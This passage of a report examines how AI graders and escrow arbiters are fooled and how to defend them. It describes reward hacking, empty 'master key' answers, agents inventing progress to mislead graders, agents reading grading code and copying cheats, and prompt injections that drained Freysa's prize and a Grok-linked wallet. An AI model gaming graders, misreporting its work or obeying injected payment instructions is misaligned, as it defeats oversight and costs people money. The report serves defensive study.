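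Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain followed √log M closely and grew far more slowly than M or √M. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained errors. Like the 2022 experiments, these used a reward model in place of people, so the shape of the curve for human preferences is still partly a guess.

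### Answers with nothing in them

The formulas describe how far quality falls, but they do not identify the answers that a grader overrates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found some by accident. They were training a model on questions with known answers. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded each attempt by reading it with the question and the reference answer, then replying yes or no. The training collapsed when the trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them, and the grader kept accepting them.

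Zhao and colleagues use the term "master keys" for inputs that contain no answer but can still get a grader to accept them, so any acceptance is a false positive. They tested ten, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on a range of graders and five sets of questions.

| Grader | Average false positive rate (%) | Worst single result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
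| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A reward model's worst result matters more than its average, since training finds whatever scores highest. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, has one of the lower average rates of being fooled, yet one master key fooled it 87% of the time on one set of questions.

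The collapse happens because the shortcut can earn more reward than attempting the problem. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted one stock opening 91% of the time. A model that can solve 30% of such problems earns an average reward of roughly 0.3 by attempting them and 0.91 by writing only the opening. The shortcut's advantage is therefore larger for weaker models and harder questions.

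Larger graders were not safer. Among Qwen models, the smallest rarely accepted a master key, but it also hardly agreed with human judgments. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with human judgments and had fairly low false positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. One plausible explanation is that a capable grader solves the question itself, compares its own solution with the reference answer, and credits the submission when those two match.

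### Better style, same content

A correct answer that has been restyled to appeal to a particular grader is much harder to object to than a master key, which anyone can see is empty. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) automated this restyling with a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of tries between options that have worked well and options that are still uncertain. The options were eight kinds of edit that change an answer's style, such as its length or tone, and are supposed to keep its meaning.

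In each round, the algorithm takes one of the best versions so far and picks the edit whose predicted gain plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. A language model rewrites the answer, the grader scores it, and the algorithm updates its predictions. It needs only the grader's scores, not its parameters.

With 25 tries per answer, more than 65% of answers scored higher. The average rise ranged from 1.3 to 2 points on a 9-point scale across the five graders. Yang and colleagues point out that this is more than the 1.1 to 1.3 points gained by the best injected instructions. But the injections had only one try each, so the comparison is unfair.

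They also tried the method on AI review of research papers. The table gives the average scores before and after.

| Grader | Original | Repeated rewriting for clarity | Random style edits | Edits chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
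| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |

On four of the five graders, random edits achieved more than 80% of the algorithm's gain. This is worse for an operator than the paper's emphasis on a clever algorithm suggests, because an author can get most of the benefit by making arbitrary changes and keeping the best-scoring version. Some of the rise in score may be luck, though, as when a buyer keeps refiling a bad claim.

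The edits also raised scores on factual questions, where clearer writing doesn't justify a higher mark as it may for an essay.

Nearly all the graders gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more italics, but they differed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 scored answers higher for having more special characters, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored them lower. Because of these differences, answers tuned to one grader gained much less from another, so a party needs repeated access to the grader that will decide its case, or at least to the same model. Limiting resubmissions and withholding exact scores should therefore help more against this tuning than against injections, which a party can often develop on a free model.

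Correcting the scores afterwards did not help. The correction, a standard method already used on a public chatbot leaderboard, estimates how much of each score comes from simple features such as length and headings, and subtracts it. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the graders were responding to something subtler.

### False accounts of progress

Graders also score AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding and booking a hotel. The grader usually receives a record of the agent's actions, screenshots, and the agent's written reasoning at each step. Developers include the reasoning to help the grader understand what happened. But it is also the agent's own account of the work being graded, like a seller's assurance that a coffee machine passed inspection.

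*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much graders rely on an agent's stated reasoning. The researchers took 800 records of agents using websites and rewrote only the reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one example, the agent had to book from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. After the researchers rewrote its reasoning to claim that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed this, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

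False claims of progress raised the false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and the small open model GLM-4.1V. Blaming invented problems with the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points, from about 16% to 23%. A confident tone with no false claims added 5 to 10 points on average. Graders that were better at interpreting images were misled less, presumably because they could check the claims against the screenshots. A grader's accuracy on the original records did not predict how well it would resist.

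An agent can mislead a grader without lying outright. In a smaller test, the researchers ran two versions of an agent on 50 tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to write confidently and play problems down. The two succeeded about equally often, but the graders overestimated the confident one's success rate by 20 to 23 percentage points. An agent trained on such grades would probably learn to write confident reports, since they would raise its score without any improvement in its work.

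The graders in these studies of appearance all date from 2024 and 2025. Current graders may do considerably better, as they do against simple injections, but newer or more expensive graders were not always safer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 came out months after GPT-o1 and did worse against master keys.

### How often current models cheat on tasks

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the job as intended. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

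| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scoring as cheating, but also reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. Some of the cheating it reports is not an attack on a grader. For example, one agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The cheating rates are therefore better evidence of how models behave when a shortcut is available than of how easily anyone could fool a particular arbiter.

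Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on hacking exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds that the models often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards, so asking a submitter whether it cheated is a weak check. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

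Agents that can see each other's work also copy each other's tricks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Rejecting the cheat was a poor deterrent, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. This is another reason to close a gap as soon as someone finds it, and a reason not to publish the rejected trick, because other agents may copy it.

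A reward model that rewards cheating can also cause harm beyond the task. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Training a grader on empty answers

The most direct remedy is to train the grader on the kind of answer that fools it, labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically describes what the solution will do. They labelled all of these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. None of the added sentences matched a master key from the test. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting graders Master-RMs.

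The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two columns give each version's accuracy on two public tests for graders.

| Training as a grader | Average false positives on master keys (%) | Worst result (%) | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
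| The same, plus 20,000 empty openings | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 | 84.40 |

The ordinary examples, which another team had assembled earlier, produced most of the improvement in the average. The empty openings mainly reduced the worst case, which is what matters in training, and barely lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B labeled the ordinary examples, and it accepts master keys two times in three. But the smaller model did not inherit this weakness, perhaps because few of the examples were empty.

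The near-zero rates may not hold beyond the ten fixed inputs used in the test, and a model trained against a Master-RM would keep searching for others. Phrases similar in meaning to a known master key can also work, and one fooled GPT-4o 16% of the time on school arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues expect that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a statement that the work has been checked, could have the same effect, but they leave those to later research.

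### Changing what the grader sees

Some protection requires no training. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the reference answer and the submission, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. This fits the idea that the grader had been solving the problem itself. On questions in ordinary prose, where the grader often needs the question to judge the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

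*Gaming the Judge* tested a warning that told graders to rely on the agent's actions and screenshots and not to trust its reasoning. When the reasoning claimed invented progress, the warning reduced the rise in false positives from 7.5 points to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o. For Pixtral, a small open model, it reduced the rise only from 36 to 32.

*Gaming the Judge* also tested a rubric, where the grader first lists the points that the agent must complete and then judges the record against them. This helped some graders, but less consistently than the warning did. The list gives the grader something definite to look for, but if the grader accepts the agent's word that a point is complete, the rubric only divides the false claim into smaller ones. Graders that became harder to manipulate often also missed more of the genuine successes, because they trusted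 the reasoning less.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer can replace the grader with a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Style and a confident introduction don't affect such a program, but it can still be wrong. On VerifyBench, the rule-based checker that Zhao and colleagues tried was right only 67% of the time, against about 94% for GPT-4o. On the harder set, it scored 76% against 84%. Such a program probably errs mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. The trained model then gets less reward than it should, but these errors are difficult to exploit.

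The program also can't detect how the submitter obtained the answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises in which the model has to find a secret string, and audited every run individually. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating. In the other passes, the model submitted the right string after looking up a published solution or reading the test file that contained the answer. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. However, the instructions increased cheating for four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the system that ran the test.

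Checkable answers therefore work best when the submitter can't get the answer without doing the task. Because it is hard to block every shortcut in advance, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to programming tasks, designed so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This resembles ICML's use of hidden phrases to catch reviewers who used AI. The benchmark reliably counts how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

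### Several reward models at once

Developers can also score each answer with an ensemble, meaning several reward models, and use the average or the lowest score. If they use the lowest, a bad answer gets a high reward only when every model overrates it. If each of three models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of empty answer, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three overrate it is 1 in 1,000. If they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 10%. Reward models trained from the same base model on the same comparisons are likely closer to the second case.

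The limited evidence supports this. Aouad and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Asking one grader several times is a poor substitute for an ensemble. When Zhao and colleagues had graders reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, the average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the large Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the small one.

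## Escrow agents that decide when money is released

An escrow agent that pays the wrong side often can't get the money back, particularly on a blockchain, where no bank can reverse a transfer. Someone therefore has to catch the mistake before the payment goes out, or the payment has to be small. This differs from grading, where a developer who finds that a reward model overrates empty answers can discard the training run and start again.

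### Where a model enters an escrow

Escrow on the marketplace has five steps: the buyer's deposit, a condition for releasing it (here, that a working coffee machine arrives), evidence from both sides, payment or refund, and a dispute if one side disagrees.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money itself, can do the marketplace's part. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. In the paper's example, one AI agent hires another for a computation, and the contract releases the payment after verifying a cryptographic proof of the result. But no such proof can show that a coffee machine worked when it left the warehouse. Someone or something has to read the photographs and statements about it, and a language model is the cheapest option available.

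The model can do more or less of the work, and the damage from fooling it grows with its powers.

| What the model does | What it outputs | What a party gains by fooling it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence | Facts, such as a delivery date | A false fact in one case |
| Decides whether the condition is met | Yes or no | A win in one case |
| Triggers the transfer | A recipient and an amount | Possibly the whole balance |

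Only the last power attracts people outside the sale, because they could use it to get the deposit. A ruling on somebody else's coffee machine is of no use to them.

### Freysa

In Freysa, the 2024 game mentioned earlier, a language model could send money but had instructions never to do so, whatever anyone said. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500. Seventy percent of the fees went into the prize. Anyone could inspect the instructions and source code. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, considers this open design a better test than the usual contest with a hidden prompt.

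In the last week of November, 195 players sent 482 messages. One player posed as a security auditor, and another argued that paying would build trust between people and machines. The winning message imitated the start of a new session with an administrator's instructions. It redefined the function for approving transfers as the one for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function, and the software sent the player the whole $47,316 prize.

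The order never to send money was in the model's input the entire time. The winning message changed what the function appeared to do, so that calling it no longer looked like sending money, without arguing against the order or changing the function itself. Any rule that exists only as text in the prompt is open to this kind of attack, because the attacker can add text about what the rule's words mean. A line of code that blocked outgoing transfers would have stopped the payment, but it would also have made the game impossible to win.

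The fees did little to deter players. By the end, a message cost $444.36, so a player needed only about a 1% chance of winning to break even. Most of each fee also went into the prize, which made the next attempt more attractive.

Freysa's code was public, so players could rehearse on a private copy and pay only for their best attempt. Its one success in 482 messages (0.2%) therefore does not measure how often attacks succeed, even against the model it used, which is now two years old. Freysa also never had to pay anyone who deserved it, so a program that refused every request would never have lost the money. A real escrow agent has to release money thousands of times, which gives an attacker many legitimate payments to imitate.

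### Later contests and real losses

Prize contests have since become larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one sponsored by Britain's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies in spring 2025, with 44 simulated scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. A smaller contest, described in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), was closer to escrow. It offered people a share of $6,500 for talking an AI agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

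In the three settings that allowed payments only to listed recipients, 140 of 76,842 runs (about 1 in 550) ended in a payment to someone else. Nearly half of these came from one participant's session. The most productive trick, a forged record that the bank's own software had already verified the recipient, worked on 7 of the 14 models. When a simple program checked every payment against the list and the limits, none of 69,297 runs ended in a forbidden payment, and permitted payments still went through in 25,370.

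Uchibeke's company makes such a check, but the result is still believable because the program compares the recipient with a list and never reads the conversation. The rate of 1 in 550 is less informative because nobody revised the attacks for each of the 14 models, and an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

In May 2026, an attacker took real money from a crypto wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker sent the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked more powers, then had Grok decode a message in Morse code. The decoded text was a payment instruction, and Bankrbot, a second bot with access to the wallet, carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the funds were later returned,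 according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

It was enough for Grok to repeat a text and for Bankrbot to obey an account it was set up to obey. An escrow could have the same weakness. If an arbiter quotes a seller's statement in its reasons, and the payment software is a language model that reads those reasons, the software receives the seller's words under the arbiter's name.

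An agent can also lose money without being attacked. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all its tokens, which its operator estimated were worth about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. *Holding Agents Accountable* points out that a check on the amount or the recipient works the same way whatever led the agent to propose the payment.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making crypto payments. Simpler scams also work on agents that buy things. When Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, repeat charges and above-list prices accounted for 79% of the successful scams. Nine of the models fell for at least one trap. Most spending caps and approved-recipient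 lists don't stop a small overcharge by an approved seller, so catching it requires comparing the charge with the agreed price.

### How AI agents pay one another

In *Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divide payments between AI agents into four stages: finding a service and its terms, authorising the payment, making it, and keeping records. They warn that a payment can go through without the service being delivered, because proof of payment doesn't show that the work was done.

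Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, checked whether 12 systems and standards guarantee that bad work goes unpaid. None fully did. Seven guaranteed it under extra assumptions, such as an honest evaluator, and five didn't guarantee it at all. Some of those five only handle payments and were never meant to judge work.

Sun and colleagues then ran ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard described earlier, on a local test blockchain, using tasks whose answers a program could check. They compared three ways of deciding when to release the money.

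| Who can approve the work | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the evaluator's account | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, but only if a program's check passes | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

These figures show what the contract permits, not how often a real evaluator would go wrong. The program's check stopped every bad payment, but half the good work went unpaid when the provider depended on the evaluator to act. Letting the provider run the check also stops clients from winning refunds by stalling the evaluator, but only for work a program can judge.

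For other work, the evaluator's honesty matters a great deal. Mao and colleagues list four attacks on it. A provider can bribe the evaluator, or secretly run both the evaluator and the provider. An attacker can register many evaluators so that the system is likely to pick one of them, or substitute a dishonest evaluator by getting a transaction processed before the official assignment. Most of these attacks are easier when new identities cost almost nothing, which is why clients want to know an agent's record before they trust it.

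### What reputation records are worth

ERC-8004, a public standard for such records, provides one registry for agents' identities, one for client feedback, and one for independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all identity and feedback entries on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. It found no live deployment of the registry for independent checks, which is the closest of the three to an arbiter.

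| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

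Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent, even without having hired it, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening a new wallet. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or a task.

The standard's own summary function takes a plain average and sets practically no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

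(n + 1) × t − n × m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 helps less than it might seem. At the median, an agent on any of the three blockchains needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

The share of coordinated reviewers is less certain than the cost of manipulation, because Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source. This method could also flag strangers who used the same exchange. Still, the flagged groups often gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another, as automated reviewers would.

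Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of payment, and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises a problem that better records would not solve. A good reputation brings larger jobs, and so a larger reward for cheating once. If an evaluator expects its reputation to earn it another $500 and can start again under a new identity, it gains more by taking a $2,000 side payment than by keeping that reputation. A clean record on $5 jobs is therefore weak evidence of how an evaluator will behave on a $5,000 job.

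### Three release rules

A marketplace that can't rely on reputation can limit its arbiter's powers. Under the loosest rule, the model reads the file, decides, and sends the money itself. This is fast and can handle unusual cases, but the only protection is the model's resistance to manipulation.

A fixed checklist takes the decision away from the model. For the coffee machine, the model might only fill in whether the buyer complained within 14 days, whether the courier recorded damage, and whether the buyer sent the machine back. A program then applies the marketplace's rules to the answers and pays. Nobody can redefine the transfer function by sending the model a message, because the model has no access to it. The parties will try to influence the answers instead, so these should come from the courier's and the marketplace's records wherever possible. Access to such records is also what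 helped a strong model most in the sales-call tests described earlier.

The strictest rule adds a second approval, a cap on payments, a delay before the money leaves, and a window in which either side can object. A second approval from the same model adds little because, as Mao and colleagues warn, one attack might work on every approver built on that model. A program is a better second approver. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model each operated a crypto wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained injections. Both models ignored a forged invoice but proposed a deposit into a fake service they had found in documentation. A fixed list of approved recipients blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two guards that relied on a language model's judgment let the deposit through.

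However, a recipient list can't settle a dispute between the buyer and the seller, because both are on it. It only keeps strangers from taking the $200. Uchibeke makes a similar point about the bank contest, where one setting led to payment requests in 79% of runs, nearly all to the approved recipient. The check let these through without establishing whether anyone was entitled to the money.

The model also must not be able to change the limits. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models lifted a user's spending cap when they could read the one-time passwords in the user's e-mail. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing caps, time limits and lists of approved recipients in the wallet or as close to it as possible.

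### What a cap and a delay do

Suppose the marketplace's 10,000 disputes are spread evenly over a year and each deposit stays in escrow for 20 days. The marketplace then pays out about $5,500 a day and holds about $110,000 at any time. It sets a cap of $8,000 a day, to leave room for busy days, and makes every payment wait L days. If an attacker gains full control over releases, and the marketplace discovers this after T days and cancels all payments still waiting, the attacker gets at most

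$8,000 × (T − L)

or nothing if L is at least as long as T. With discovery after four days, the largest possible losses are as follows.

| Protection | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| None | $110,000 |
| 3-day delay, no cap | $110,000 |
| Cap, no delay | $32,000 |
| Cap and 3-day delay | $8,000 |
| Cap and 5-day delay | $0 |

A delay alone doesn't help if it ends before anyone notices the attack, because the attacker can order every payment on the first day. With a cap, even a short delay reduces the loss. The marketplace can also shorten T by telling both sides as soon as a payment is waiting, since a buyer who sees their deposit going to a stranger will complain quickly.

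The two limits do much less against a trick that wins ordinary cases. In the earlier calculation of when an attack is profitable, such a trick cost $21,000 and brought in $100,000 over 10,000 cases. Each payment is $200, goes to a real party, and is within the cap, so only the objection window helps. If 60% of the wronged parties object and a reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, the gain falls by 48% to $52,000, and the trick is still profitable. If parties who rightly lost object just as often, the marketplace has 6,000 objections a year to review.

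### Slower payments and unforeseen disputes

At 8% annual interest, a five-day delay costs about 22 cents on each $200 payment, or $2,200 over the year. Compared with using the cap alone, the delay is worth that cost if the yearly chance of a four-day takeover is above about 7%. But the winning parties are the ones who have to wait, and a small seller who needs the $200 to buy more stock loses more than 22 cents.

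Each extra approval also adds another way for a payment to get stuck. If two approvers are each unavailable for 1% of cases, independently, about 2% of payments get stuck. The marketplace then needs a default for when an approver doesn't respond. Whether that default is refunding the buyer or paying the seller, the side it favors has a reason to stall.

Checklists work poorly for cases nobody anticipated. The coffee machine may work but have a plug for another country, or the courier may have lost its records. A contract on a blockchain is particularly rigid, because changing its rules takes another transaction, with a fee and a wait. The marketplace can add a "none of these" answer that sends the case to a person, but a party who would lose under the checklist then has a reason to make an ordinary case look unusual. If reviewers are more generous than the checklist, such cases will become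 more common. The marketplace can watch for this by comparing how often each large seller's disputes get that answer.

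## Who chooses, owns and supplies the arbiter

Payment caps, delays and checklists limit what buyers and sellers can do to an arbiter, but they hardly restrict the marketplace, which chooses the model and the criteria (P and C in the earlier notation) before the first dispute. A model can therefore ignore every irrelevant addition, respond to all the real evidence, and still produce the results wanted by whoever chose it.

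### The same 99 disputes under three models

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, which sells dispute resolution by randomly selected members of the public. The complaints concern unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which language models judged 99 of these cases. Each model had the same instruction files and decision rules as the human jurors and ruled for either the consumer or the company.

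| Model | Consumer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors' results than ChatGPT did. Its successor, Opus 4.8, gave a different verdict in 11 cases, and ten of those changes favoured the company. If the changes were only random variation between runs, they would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 85 tries. So Opus 4.8 very probably leans further toward the company on these cases than Opus 4.7 does.

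One of the changed verdicts concerned a payment of about $60 on a card that its owner had not used since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. It judged a data breach at another company to be the more likely explanation.

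A human arbitrator could defend either ruling. The experiment has no answer key, and the jurors may have been too generous, so it can't establish which model judges best. But it suggests that the instructions didn't specify how much a customer has to prove, and that each model applied its own standard.

The article's three writers are Federico Ast, who founded and runs Kleros, William George, who directs its research, and Robert Dean, who sits on its supervisory board. They recommend having a panel of models decide each case, which resembles the service Kleros already sells with human jurors. Their commercial interest is a reason for more caution about that recommendation than about the counts, because they have made the data available.

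### What the choice is worth

A company can run the same experiment privately on its own old disputes, then write the most favourable model into its contracts. The customer who accepts the contract sees at most the model's name. Wolters Kluwer compares this selection with the effort parties to commercial arbitration already put into choosing arbitrators. There, however, both sides usually have lawyers who know the candidates' records.

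If models differed as much on coffee machine disputes as they did on Lemon's cases, replacing Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT 5.5 would lower buyers' chance of winning by 11 percentage points. Over the marketplace's 10,000 disputes, worth $2 million, that would move about $222,000 from buyers to sellers. The large seller's 30-point trick brought in only $60,000 and required adding something to the case file that a detector might find, while choosing a model adds nothing to the file.

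The gain grows with the number of options. Suppose the buyers' win rate is normally distributed across possible set-ups, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the win rate under the most seller-friendly of 5 set-ups will be about 4.7 points below the mean, and under the most seller-friendly of 20 about 7.5 points below. Five models with four wordings of the instructions make 20 set-ups, and the marketplace could give a respectable reason for choosing any of them.

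A marketplace could end up with a biased arbiter without meaning to. If sellers pay its fees, and it drops whichever model draws the most complaints from them, it will gradually select for models that favour sellers, much as training can select for padded answers.

Buyers would struggle to notice a fall in the win rate from 14% to 5%. An observer needs about 160 disputes under each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The large seller has 1,000 disputes, so it can detect such a change, but a buyer with only one dispute cannot.

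### An arbiter that both sides accept

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it is not a party to the cases, and it uses its AI arbitrator only if both parties agree. Otherwise the dispute follows the ordinary procedure. In May 2026, Gorer described how a construction case proceeds.

The claimant files the case on the AAA's platform and the respondent answers. The AI extracts the claims, organises the submissions into an account of the case, and proposes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to review. It then writes a summary and a draft award, which the human arbitrator can revise or reject. The AAA expects cases to finish 20% to 25% faster and cost 35% to 45% less than in traditional document-only arbitration.

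The parties therefore know that an AI is involved and have a say on conflicts of interest. But Gorer's list of safeguards doesn't include telling them which model and version wrote the draft, or how often that model's drafts favour claimants. A conflict checklist would normally cover ties between people and companies, but a model's drafts can favour one side without such ties.

The AAA used its own past construction awards to shape its system's legal reasoning, which could produce a bias of this kind. Gorer points out that arbitration awards are often confidential, so the training set may be incomplete or selective. Gorer adds that if past awards consistently favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the system's drafts may do so too. A builder who uses one of those clauses would then benefit without having done anything to the arbiter.

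Mutual consent protects both parties only if they know roughly the same things. A builder who has been through 50 of these cases has some idea of how the drafts tend to come out and can agree to the AI when that suits them. A homeowner with a single dispute has to decide based on the expected savings.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a government minister. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). He argued that Diella needs no pay and has no personal interests or cousins, and that cousins are "a big issue in Albania", according to Pillay's *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government* (2025).

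A model has no relatives to hire, but Rama also called Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father", as Anliker recounts in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. An official who was very loyal to the prime minister would not usually count as an independent check on government contracts.

The legal arrangements also put Rama in control. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so the presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which answers directly to him, built the system with Microsoft by further training one of OpenAI's GPT models. AKSHI's head of AI told Pillay that the agency logs and monitors everything, but DW found in October 2025 that the government had released no details about the training data, the code or the human supervision.

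In practice, Diella has decided very little. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services, and by October it had issued more than 36,000 documents to citizens. The government planned to use it to draft the terms of tenders, specify who may bid, set a maximum price and check bidders' documents, with a human procurement expert signing off on each task. In January 2026, Jakes's *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* still described its work on tenders as starting soon. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice apparently from 2026, gives the following autumn as the target for bringing AI into procurement. None of these accounts mentions a tender that Diella has awarded.

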